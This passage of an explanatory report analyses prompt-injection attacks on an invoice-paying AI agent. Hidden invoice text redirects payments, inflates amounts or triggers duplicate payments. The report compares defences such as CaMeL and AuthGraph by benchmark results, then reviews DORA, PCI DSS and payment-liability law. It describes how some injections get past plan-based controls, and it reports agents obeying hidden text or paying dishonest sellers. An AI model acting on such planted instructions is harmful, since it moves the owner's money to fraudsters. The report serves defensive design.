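| Second agent that reads the same attachment | It may accept the change for the same reason as the first | Perhaps on Tuesday |
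| Human approver who sees the invoice and the amount | The invoice is genuine and the amount is correct | It doesn't |
| Human approver who sees that the account has changed | The approver asks why, or clicks through | Probably before Thursday's run |
| Call to the supplier before the change takes effect | The supplier says it has not changed banks | Before the new account becomes active |

The list of actions is the cheapest of the controls that work, and it takes effect first. It would have to sit in the host or a gateway, because it needs to recognize the agent and the accounting system can identify only AP-INTEGRATION. It also doesn't help if an employee makes the change after reading a fraudulent email. The call to the supplier works whether the agent or an employee makes the change, so it is the best single control in the table. It takes a few minutes per change. The administrators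 make about 40 changes a month, so even at 15 minutes each the calls would take only ten hours a month.

Once the agent can no longer edit the supplier file, the attacker's next move is to have it draft a payment with the false account number. Checking the payment against the file, which was useless in the case shown in the table, now stops the payment because the file still has the right number. The check adds very little protection unless the company protects the file first.

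The limits don't stop the €48,200 payment because it is an ordinary amount for this supplier. They would matter if the attacker tried to redirect 20 invoices, because the agent can draft no more than €150,000 of payments a day. The attacker could also be the supplier itself, hiding text in the invoice to get paid for parts it never delivered. In that case the account number would be correct, the call would confirm it, and the payment could go through on Thursday as usual.

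## Permitted actions with a malicious cause

Suppose the manufacturer has replaced AP-INTEGRATION, and the invoice agent now has its own identity and a narrow token. The agent cannot edit supplier records, and software blocks any payment above €50,000 or to an account outside the supplier file. A hostile document can still cause at least three kinds of payment that these rules allow.

**A duplicate payment to a real supplier.** The manufacturer has already paid a supplier €48,200. A week later, hidden text in an email claims that the bank returned the payment, and the agent drafts it again. The money goes to the genuine supplier, who may send it back. But a fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox could ask the manufacturer to return the "overpayment" to a different account.

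A supplier sends an invoice for €12,400 with hidden instructions to add a €30,000 tooling charge. The agent drafts a payment of €42,400, which is under the cap. A dishonest supplier, or an employee who can take money from the supplier's account, keeps the extra €30,000.

**The attacker may already be an approved supplier.** For example, a small repair firm does honest work for a year, then invoices €9,800 for repairs it never made. Hidden text in the invoice claims that the plant manager has confirmed the work. The account number matches the supplier file.

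In all three cases, the log correctly records the invoice agent, the clerk it was acting for and a valid token that covers the action. Identity controls establish who is acting and what they may do, but these payments are wrong because of what the agent read.

### Checking authority and content together

One remedy is to track provenance (where each piece of data came from) while the agent is working, so that software can use it to stop a payment as well as explain one afterwards. Surapani and colleagues propose checking records of the path of authority and the path of content before each tool call.

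A clerk asks an agent to enter the morning's invoices and prepare the payments. The agent drafts one payment for a new invoice and a duplicate of an earlier payment because an email claims that the earlier one bounced. The agent is permitted to draft both, so the decision to allow each payment must consider what caused it as well as whether it is permitted.

| Record checked | New invoice | "Returned" payment | Result |
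|---|---|---|---|
| Authority only | The agent may draft payments | The agent may draft payments | Both go through |
| Content only | An outside document influenced it | An outside document influenced it | Neither goes through |
| Both | The clerk asked for it, and the invoice supplied the details | Only the email asked for it | The first goes through |

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, express the content half of this decision as a function A(r, f). It equals 1 if source r may determine fact f for the current task, and 0 otherwise. If fields f₁ to fₖ of a call came from sources r₁ to rₖ, the combined rule is roughly

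allow = (the token covers the action) and A(r₁, f₁) = … = A(rₖ, fₖ) = 1

The choice of tool counts as one of the fields. An invoice can have A = 1 for the amount and A = 0 for the account number, which a single label such as "trusted" could not express.

Surapani and colleagues also recommend that an agent that has read untrusted content get fresh authorization before it writes anything. The invoice agent reads untrusted content all day, so this rule would apply to every payment it drafts. The manufacturer therefore needs software that can make most of these authorization decisions without a person.

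### CaMeL, step by step

The design that most later work uses for comparison is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it combines Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models with older methods of tracking how information moves through a program. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request, but no invoices, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
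2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a detail from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy check examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

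A simplified plan for one invoice might be:

```
invoice = read_attachment("invoice-118")
details = extract(invoice, "supplier", "amount")
account = supplier_file(details.supplier).account
enter_invoice(details.supplier, details.amount)
draft_payment(details.supplier, account, details.amount)
```

This plan would have stopped the original €48,200 attack. It contains no step that edits a supplier record, and the hidden text cannot add one because the privileged model finished the plan before anyone opened the invoice.

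The inflated invoice is harder to stop. Hidden text can make the quarantined model return €42,400 instead of €12,400, and the interpreter will put that value into the payment. A fixed plan protects the order of the steps but not the values that pass through them, so only the policy check in the fifth step can stop the payment.

### Results and cost in completed tasks

Researchers have re-run CaMeL alongside their own rival designs from 2026, which are meant to keep CaMeL's security while letting the agent complete more tasks.

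*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which lets the agent read everything but checks its tool calls against a separate plan. To make the plan, a model that has seen only the user's request and the list of tools decides which tool may supply each important value. In the paper's example, a hotel listing contains a fake flight code. The agent tries to book that flight, but the plan allows flight codes only from the flight search.

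*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, which gives each argument in a tool call a role. For instance, a web page may supply the body of an email but not the recipient. AuthorityFlow, designed by Wang, Ma and colleagues, specifies which sources may determine which facts, then traces each argument back to its source.

| Test and model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
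|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None | 79% | 40% |
| | CaMeL | 53% | 0% |
| | AuthGraph | 76% | 1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | None | 60% | 11% |
| | CaMeL | 31% | 0% |
| | PACT | 46% | 0% |
| FactAuthBench, Qwen3.6-27B | None | 90% | 93% |
| | CaMeL | 44% | 0.7% |
| | AuthorityFlow | 83% | 9% |

FactAuthBench extends AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases in which the attacker keeps the intended action but changes a value such as the recipient. It is the closest of these tests to the inflated invoice. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. AuthorityFlow completed almost twice as many, but about one attack in 11 succeeded against it, which seems far too many for a payment system with no other checks.

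CaMeL was also slower in the AuthGraph tests, taking 49 seconds per task, compared with ten for AuthGraph and five without a defence. On a second benchmark, with more open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed none, while AuthGraph completed 51% with GPT-4o.

These comparisons may be unfair to CaMeL, because a research team usually knows its own system better than a rival's. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 48% of tasks in the AuthGraph tests and 31% in the PACT tests, so the set-up matters a good deal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems plausible, since most of the models in the table are old. Entering invoices is also more predictable than the open-ended tasks on which CaMeL failed.

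The newer designs are more flexible partly because they rely more on a model's judgement. AuthorityFlow uses a second model to trace and check values. Replacing that model with Llama 3.3 raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 9% to 24%. PACT's final check simply compares labels, but software has to infer those labels. On 20 real tools, the software assigned the right role to 87% of arguments and the right source to 77%. A wrong label can block a genuine payment or let a false one through.

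### The invoice agent's problem

Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that would stop the inflated payment:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan", and "tainted" means that a value depends on untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids sending money if an untrusted source has influenced the recipient or the amount.

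This rule would block every payment by the invoice agent. The amount and the supplier's name come from the invoice. Even the account number depends on the invoice, because the invoice determines which entry in the supplier file the plan opens.

A rule that accepts only values the user has stated would fail for the same reason. A clerk who asks for "this morning's invoices" names no supplier, account or amount. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check that required each recipient or destination to appear word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 attacks but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, which used descriptions such as "my manager" instead of an address.

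The manufacturer therefore needs a separate rule for each field.

| Field | Acceptable source | What a dishonest invoice can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The invoice, if it matches an open order | Name another supplier with an open order |
| Account number | The supplier file | Nothing, unless someone has changed the file |
| Amount | The invoice, if the order and delivery support it | Claim anything up to what they support |
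| Payment reference | The invoice | Carry text that another agent may read later |

The last row is easy to overlook. Ameur and colleagues built a system that checks values against both their source and the user's request. In their main test, it stopped 176 of 200 attacks, and the 24 that succeeded all changed content such as an email's subject or a file's text. A payment reference seems equally harmless, but it can cause harm if an agent reads it in a bank transaction.

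Sometimes the account number has to come from the invoice too, as with a new supplier's first bill. For such cases, PACT lets a trusted procedure issue a certificate that allows a particular value to fill a particular role, while the value keeps the label showing where it came from. The manufacturer could certify account numbers only by phoning the supplier. For a new supplier, the phone number would have to come from the signed contract or another independent source.

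Provenance is less useful when the proper source is false. AuthGraph excludes both attacks that corrupt the authoritative source and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do what an email asks. Both exclusions matter in accounts payable. The invoice is the proper source for the amount the supplier is claiming, so a perfect provenance record would show that the inflated €42,400 came from the proper source.

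Trusted sources can also supply the wrong value. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases in which the agent took a recipient or destination from trusted internal material, but not the one the user had authorized. A check that looked only at provenance allowed all 50. Their own system blocked all 50 and completed the 50 matching legitimate tasks, but the researchers had given it a correct statement of what each user wanted. In real use, a model would have to infer the user's intent from the request, and a request to enter the morning's invoices contains little information about which recipients or destinations the user has authorized.

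### When legitimate payments look like attacks

Some defences look for signs that outside text influenced an action, without first deciding which sources are allowed to set which fields. Ahad and colleagues found that a common measure of this influence can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. They also tested how well such signals work for deciding which actions to block.

With a simple threshold set to flag no authorized actions, the measure caught only 25% of unauthorized actions when Llama calculated the scores and 38% when Gemma did.

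AgentWatcher applies written rules to the text that influenced an action. It did better when the outside text agreed with the user's request, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and four of 24 authorized ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, authorized or not. An attacker could therefore get a genuine payment flagged just by putting a conflicting instruction in an invoice. In a separate test, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to zero, but the share of useful work completed fell from 60% to 28%.

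AttriGuard tests whether the agent would make the same call if outside text had less control over it. It blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its results were better when agents could continue after a block. With conflicting text present, the unauthorized outcome occurred in two of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 17 of 70 without it. But in all nine runs where it blocked an authorized action, the agent failed to achieve what the user had authorized.

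A finance department would probably turn off software that blocked nearly half of its legitimate payments. Invoices normally influence payments. That influence can justify a closer look, but the decision to block the payment should depend on whether the invoice was allowed to determine the field it influenced.

### Losses with no injection at all

A seller can also overcharge an agent without hiding any instructions. *Agentic Commerce Bench*, by Srivastava and Paul, simulates 20 kinds of fraud against agents that make small online payments. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should. The traffic is synthetic, though the researchers based it on real prices and payments. They work for Gordon AI and built the detectors they tested.

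The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds. They flagged 3% of sessions with an overcharge and 6.5% of honest sessions. Prices also varied in honest sessions, where about one purchase in seven cost over 15% more than the quote. To keep false alarms within the set limit, the detectors had to allow prices up to 45% above the quote, and most overcharges stayed within that range.

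Duplicate payments were much easier to find. The detectors flagged every session in which a seller provoked repeated payments, and 410 of 411 in which the agent paid twice by accident. They relied on an identifier for each intended purchase, because two payments for one item otherwise look the same as two purchases of that item. The accidental cases arose when a payment failed and the agent retried it under a new payment identifier.

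*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how current models respond to dishonest sellers. Twelve models each attempted 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers with small amounts of real digital currency. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error.

Other models were much easier to cheat. When a seller asked agents to pay again for something they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. They accepted a price above the seller's listed price in 60 of 343 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, paid all nine. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between these two is hard to attribute to chance.

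These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller cheated an agent. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before payment, but did not test such checks. A program with accurate records could in principle have caught most of these 112 cases.

### Matching the payment to the order

Finance departments already do a version of these checks when they compare an invoice with the delivery record and the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price. Srivastava and Paul suggest that tying each payment to an order in this way would make overcharging easier to detect. An agreed price gives the software a firmer basis for comparison than the usual market range.

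For goods, one rule covers much of the problem:

already paid on this order + new payment ≤ quantity received × agreed price

Suppose the €48,200 invoice was for 2,410 parts at €20 each. Once the manufacturer has paid for them, a second payment would bring the left side to €96,400 while the right side stayed at €48,200, so the software would refuse it. Changing the invoice number doesn't help the attacker, because the rule counts payments against the order.

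| Case | Payment history | Order and price | Delivery or proof of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payment of €48,200 | Catches it | Catches it, since the order is fully paid | Catches it, since there was no second delivery |
| €42,400 instead of €12,400 | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it if the goods arrived |
| €9,800 for repairs never made | Misses it | Catches it only if nobody ordered the repairs | Catches it if someone checks the work |

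As with the other payment checks, an ordinary program should do the matching, using records that neither the agent nor the supplier can edit.

Any tolerance gives a dishonest supplier some room to overcharge. If the manufacturer accepts invoices up to 2% above the order, a supplier could add €964 to a €48,200 bill every month. The manufacturer can limit this by applying the tolerance to the supplier's total for the year as well as to each invoice.

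Many payments for electricity, legal fees and urgent repairs have no matching order or delivery, and an employee may confirm work that nobody did. A supplier can also deliver a cheaper part than the one it charged for. Srivastava and Paul included that kind of fraud as a control because none of the evidence they modelled could reveal it, and their detectors flagged it less often than honest purchases. Someone has to inspect the part to catch it.

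## Rules on shared accounts and liability for losses

The manufacturer probably broke no law by letting eight users share AP-INTEGRATION. The most specific rules on shared accounts bind financial firms and organizations that handle payment card data. The manufacturer would probably also have to bear the €48,200 loss itself. Payment law gives most of its protection to consumers and very small businesses, and even their position is unclear when an attacker deceives an agent instead of a person.

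### DORA and financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law on the computer systems of banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. The detailed requirements for accounts are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is also binding.

Article 21 requires each firm to have an access policy that limits shared accounts "to the extent possible" and ensures that users can be identified for their actions at all times. The policy must also follow least privilege and avoid giving anyone a combination of access rights that could be used to bypass a control. A bank with an account like AP-INTEGRATION would have trouble meeting each of these requirements.

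A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own, allows shared accounts in exceptional circumstances that the firm has specified, as long as someone remains accountable for what happens through them. A bank whose old ledger has only one login could probably rely on this exception if it put a gateway in front of the ledger and recorded who made each request.

The regulation does not mention AI agents, but Article 20 requires firms to uniquely identify the people and "systems" that access their information. An agent that logs in to a ledger is a system on any ordinary reading. The stricter requirement of one account per user covers only the staff of the firm and of its technology suppliers. A bank must therefore distinguish its agents from other software, but has some freedom in how it does so. It is also unclear what counts as a single system. If a European bank ran several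 agents under one login, as BNY does with its digital employees, it could argue that together they are one system.

Firms must review access rights at least once a year, and every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. These reviews could catch an agent whose account has gained permissions for someone else's work. According to the text in Advisera's *Article 33*, smaller firms under a simplified regime must still apply least privilege and be able to identify users, but the provision on user accountability doesn't require them to limit shared accounts.

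### Payment card rules

Card companies and banks impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) by contract, not by law, on organizations that store, process or transmit card data. The standard doesn't cover the manufacturer's payments to suppliers, because they are made by bank transfer. But if the manufacturer's refund agent handles customers' card numbers, the standard could apply to AP-INTEGRATION.

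PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allows shared credentials only as an exception, under six conditions listed in Cloudaware's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic accounts*. The circumstances must be exceptional, and the shared use must end when they do. The organization must document a business reason, management must approve the use, and someone must confirm the individual's identity beforehand. Every action must be attributable to an individual. PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, explains in *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* that the requirement applies to all shared credentials, not only those of administrators.

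A separate requirement, 8.6.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *8.6.1 If accounts used by systems or applications*, imposes the same kind of conditions on accounts made for software when a person can log in to them. Schellman, an audit firm, reads both requirements as covering only accounts that people can log in to. On that reading, if the standard applied to AP-INTEGRATION, the four administrators could not keep using the account for routine work. But if the company blocked manual logins, the three agents and the nightly batch job could go on sharing one key without breaking either requirement.

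Requirement 7.2.5, in WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts*, partly fills that gap by limiting each software account to the least privileges the system or application needs to operate. This works well when only one program uses the account. When four programs share it, though, the company can argue that the account needs every permission that any of them needs.

The PCI SSC expects more in its *AI Principles*, published in September 2025. Each AI system should have its own credentials, which the organization can track and revoke, and a single person should be responsible for what the system does. Logs should capture the prompts and the reasoning where possible. AI systems should not give management-level approvals, although they may advise the person who does, so a second agent should not approve payments in place of a manager. The council describes these as guidance. The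 only mandatory item on its list restates that PCI DSS applies to AI systems too.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly those with shares or bonds on US markets. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's reports. Since 1977, US securities law has also required these companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization.

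None of these provisions mentions shared accounts, so they contain no specific ban or list of exceptions. They also do not distinguish between entries posted by people and those posted by agents. In practice, auditors test who can change financial records and whether the same identity can prepare and approve a transaction, and AP-INTEGRATION would do badly in such a test.

Auditors judge a weak control by the misstatement it could allow, whether or not one has occurred, so the size of the theft is not decisive. A loss of €48,200 would be tiny for a large manufacturer, but the account used to steal it can also post journal entries and release payments of any size. If there is a reasonable possibility that this access would lead to a material error in the financial statements, management has to report a material weakness, which would probably worry the finance chief more than the missing payment.

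### What supervisors said in 2026

Financial supervisors published a lot about AI in 2026, but little of it created new duties for agents' accounts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) came closest in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds an agent or buys one. Firms should also prepare for customers' agents by working out how to recognize them, what the customer has consented to and what each agent may do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on.

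*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company whose agent starts transactions or moves money may need the FCA's authorization, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA's web page is guidance, but the licensing requirement behind it is law, and the FCA said it would intervene against unlicensed services if necessary.

More specific rules may follow. The FCA said in March that it would consider whether agent payments require changes to regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). By October, it was planning a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance, recommends letting consumers give agents limited authority and revoke it, and discusses a separate,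 verifiable identity for each agent. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recognizes that the UK has not yet defined agent identity and warns of incompatible standards if the market develops its own.

In July 2026, the European Central Bank wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), mainly warns that attackers can use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster. The banks had to submit action plans by 31 October. Service accounts appear only in an annex of measures for the banks to consider, alongside least privilege and comprehensive logging. A bank that gave its invoice agent its own account with limited permissions would be following this advice, but the letter does not require it to. Buch stressed that DORA's requirements still apply.

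The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) is the least binding of these documents, as it is explicitly neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of policy. Its most useful idea for payments is that a firm should control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. The inflated €42,400 payment, for example, was a permitted action that nobody at the manufacturer intended.

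For account design, DORA matters more to a European bank than anything its supervisors said this year. Like NIST's voluntary work, most of the 2026 statements describe good practice but don't set consequences for firms that depart from it.

### A deceived agent under UK law

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, gives an example of the liability problem. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved this particular payment.

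Under UK law, the owner has two possible ways to get the money back. One is to argue that the payment was unauthorized, in which case the bank has to refund it. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented, but the payer can consent in advance without approving each transaction. The bank can therefore argue that the owner consented when setting up the agent.

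The owner would answer that permission to pay an invoice does not cover a payment made on a fraudster's hidden instructions. RUSI points out that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified account numbers is much narrower than authority to choose recipients. The rules do not make clear which kind of authority customers grant when they connect an agent.

The other possibility is reimbursement for authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who are consumers, charities or microenterprises, and RUSI's small business would qualify. But the rules require the fraudster to have used dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in this case the fraudster deceived software.

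The payment may therefore not qualify for a refund under the first set of rules because it counts as authorized, or for reimbursement under the second because it had too little human involvement. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) similarly argues that a payment by a deceived agent may remain legally authorized even though the consumer exercised no meaningful judgement.

Arguably, the fraudster did deceive the business, through its agent. If a fraudster tricks a bookkeeper, few people would say that only the bookkeeper was deceived. This reading seems more sensible because the reimbursement rules are meant to protect people from this kind of loss. But the FCA or a court would have to adopt it, and until then a bank has a credible argument for refusing to reimburse the business.

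Under English law, a bank has a duty not to carry out a payment instruction from a customer's agent if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Supreme Court decided in 2023 that individuals who authorize a payment themselves cannot rely on this duty. *Payment fraud*, by the law firm RPC, explains that this is because no agent acts between them and the bank. An AI agent does act between them, but the duty developed for human agents, and it is uncertain whether it extends to software. In 2025, the High Court held a payment company liable under the same duty in *Hamblin v Moorwand*, and the Court of Appeal heard an appeal in June 2026.

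None of this would help the manufacturer much. A company that handles 500 invoices a day is unlikely to be a microenterprise. The €48,200 also went out in the company's own payment run, which makes the payment look authorized.

### Consumer and business accounts in the EU and the US

EU and US payment law both protect consumers much better than companies. The main EU law is the second Payment Services Directive. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover consumers, while Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, covers most business transfers.

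| | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The bank refunds an unauthorized payment. The customer usually bears at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence | The bank and the company can agree to drop many of these protections, including the €50 limit |
| US | The customer's loss from an unauthorized transfer is often limited to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login promptly | The company usually bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

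Liability depends on whether the payment was unauthorized. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to an account generally bears the loss if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary gives family members and colleagues as examples. A bank could argue that the company behind an agent is in the same position, and that a consumer who gave the agent a password therefore has no claim when it overspends.

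An American company can still escape the loss if it proves that the fraud came neither through someone it had entrusted with payments nor through access obtained from a source it controlled. This would be hard to prove if an invoice agent was hijacked, because the attack came through the company's own software.

In the EU, a bank has generally executed a payment correctly if it sent the money to the account number the customer supplied. Since October 2025, euro-area banks must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number before the customer authorizes a transfer. That check could well have exposed the attacker's account in the €48,200 example. However, companies may opt out when they submit multiple payments as a batch, as they do in a payment run. The manufacturer should opt back in if its bank can handle the checks.

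### Who should bear the loss

One argument for leaving the loss with the customer is that the customer chose the agent, decided what it could pay and could have required a telephone call before any change of bank details. Another is that if banks refund every mistake by an agent, customers have less reason to set limits, and careful customers pay for careless ones through higher fees. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, took a similar position in October 2026. According to RUSI, he warned of "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

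This argument is persuasive for a large company but less so for a shop with three employees. The shop's owner can't test a model's resistance to injection, and even specialists disagree about how to measure it.

A bank is better able to absorb the loss and can see patterns across many customers, such as an account that suddenly receives money from dozens of unrelated businesses. UK law already makes banks reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, even though a third party committed it. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article from the law firm Freshfields, suggests that regulators might take the same approach to agents. The sending and receiving institutions would then share the cost equally, up to £85,000.

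But the bank doesn't see the invoice or control the agent. Freshfields also points out that a burst of payment requests, which fraud systems usually treat as a sign of a compromised account, can be normal for an agent. If banks had to cover the losses from every hijacked agent, they might block agents altogether.

Agent providers could answer that banks can reduce the risk without blocking anyone. Open banking, which lets customers authorize other companies to use their bank accounts, allows agents to start payments directly, and card networks are introducing tokens with spending limits. A customer who can give an agent this kind of access doesn't need to share a password. Freshfields asks whether the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, effectively obliges banks to accommodate agents, but accepts that a bank may sometimes have to restrict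 them to protect customers.

The agent's provider should probably pay more than it would under the current UK reimbursement rules, because of the provider and the banks, only the provider can fix a flaw in the agent for all its customers at once. If the same hidden text worked on 10,000 small businesses that use the same product, and each lost £900, the total loss would be £9 million. Under an equal split, the sending banks would pay half, the receiving banks would pay the other half, and the provider would pay nothing.

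PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that nobody can hold an agent legally responsible under existing US law. The provider is a company and can pay, but it might reply that it can't see the customer's supplier file and did not decide to let the agent pay new accounts. Its contract may also exclude or limit its liability. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear who is currently liable and expects new rules on consent and on how to allocate losses.

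Banks should probably refund consumers and very small businesses first, then recover some or all of the money from the agent's provider if the agent was hijacked. Victims would then deal only with the bank, and the dispute about the software would be between two companies that have lawyers to handle it. Freshfields recommends that financial institutions consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract while the law is uncertain. It seems reasonable to leave more of the loss with larger companies, because they can negotiate their own contracts and have the staff to phone their suppliers.

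### Disputes without attribution

Any such arrangement depends on knowing what happened. If the owner of RUSI's small business had given the agent their bank login, the bank's log would look much the same in four different cases.

| What happened | Likely result for a UK microenterprise |
|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password | The bank refunds an unauthorized payment |
| A fraudster deceived the owner into paying | The bank reimburses APP fraud |
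| Hidden text made the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear under both sets of rules |
| The agent misread an honest invoice and paid the wrong account | The business probably has to recover the money from the recipient |

An honest owner may not know which of these occurred. A dishonest one could describe whichever case leads to a refund.

When a consumer denies having authorized a payment, UK and EU rules generally require the bank to prove otherwise, so the bank tends to lose if the records are poor. The rules also require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means two independent checks, such as a password and a phone. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a bank that fails to apply these checks when required will generally have to refund the consumer. An agent can't give a fingerprint or respond to a phone prompt in the usual way, and Freshfields finds that no current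 rule explicitly provides for authentication started by something other than a human. One practical solution is a short-lived token showing that the customer passed the checks earlier and what they allowed the agent to do.

Such a token could also help settle whether the customer consented to a payment. If it limited the agent to existing suppliers at verified account numbers, the customer would have a much stronger claim that a payment to anyone else was unauthorized. If it let the agent pay anyone up to £1,000, the bank would have the better argument for a payment within that limit. Without a record of the limits, both sides have to reconstruct what the customer meant to allow when setting up the agent months earlier.

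A claim against the provider requires different evidence, because the customer has to show that the agent followed hidden text. The provider may be the only party with the agent's trace, and it has little reason to volunteer a record that proves its product failed. The customer should therefore secure the right to those records in the contract. Freshfields considers a complete audit trail essential for both resolving disputes and investigating fraud.

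The manufacturer would have an even harder time recovering the €48,200 from the company that supplied its invoice agent, because it would first have to show that the agent changed the bank details. The agent's supplier could point out that seven other users had the same key, and the manufacturer could not use the log to rule them out.
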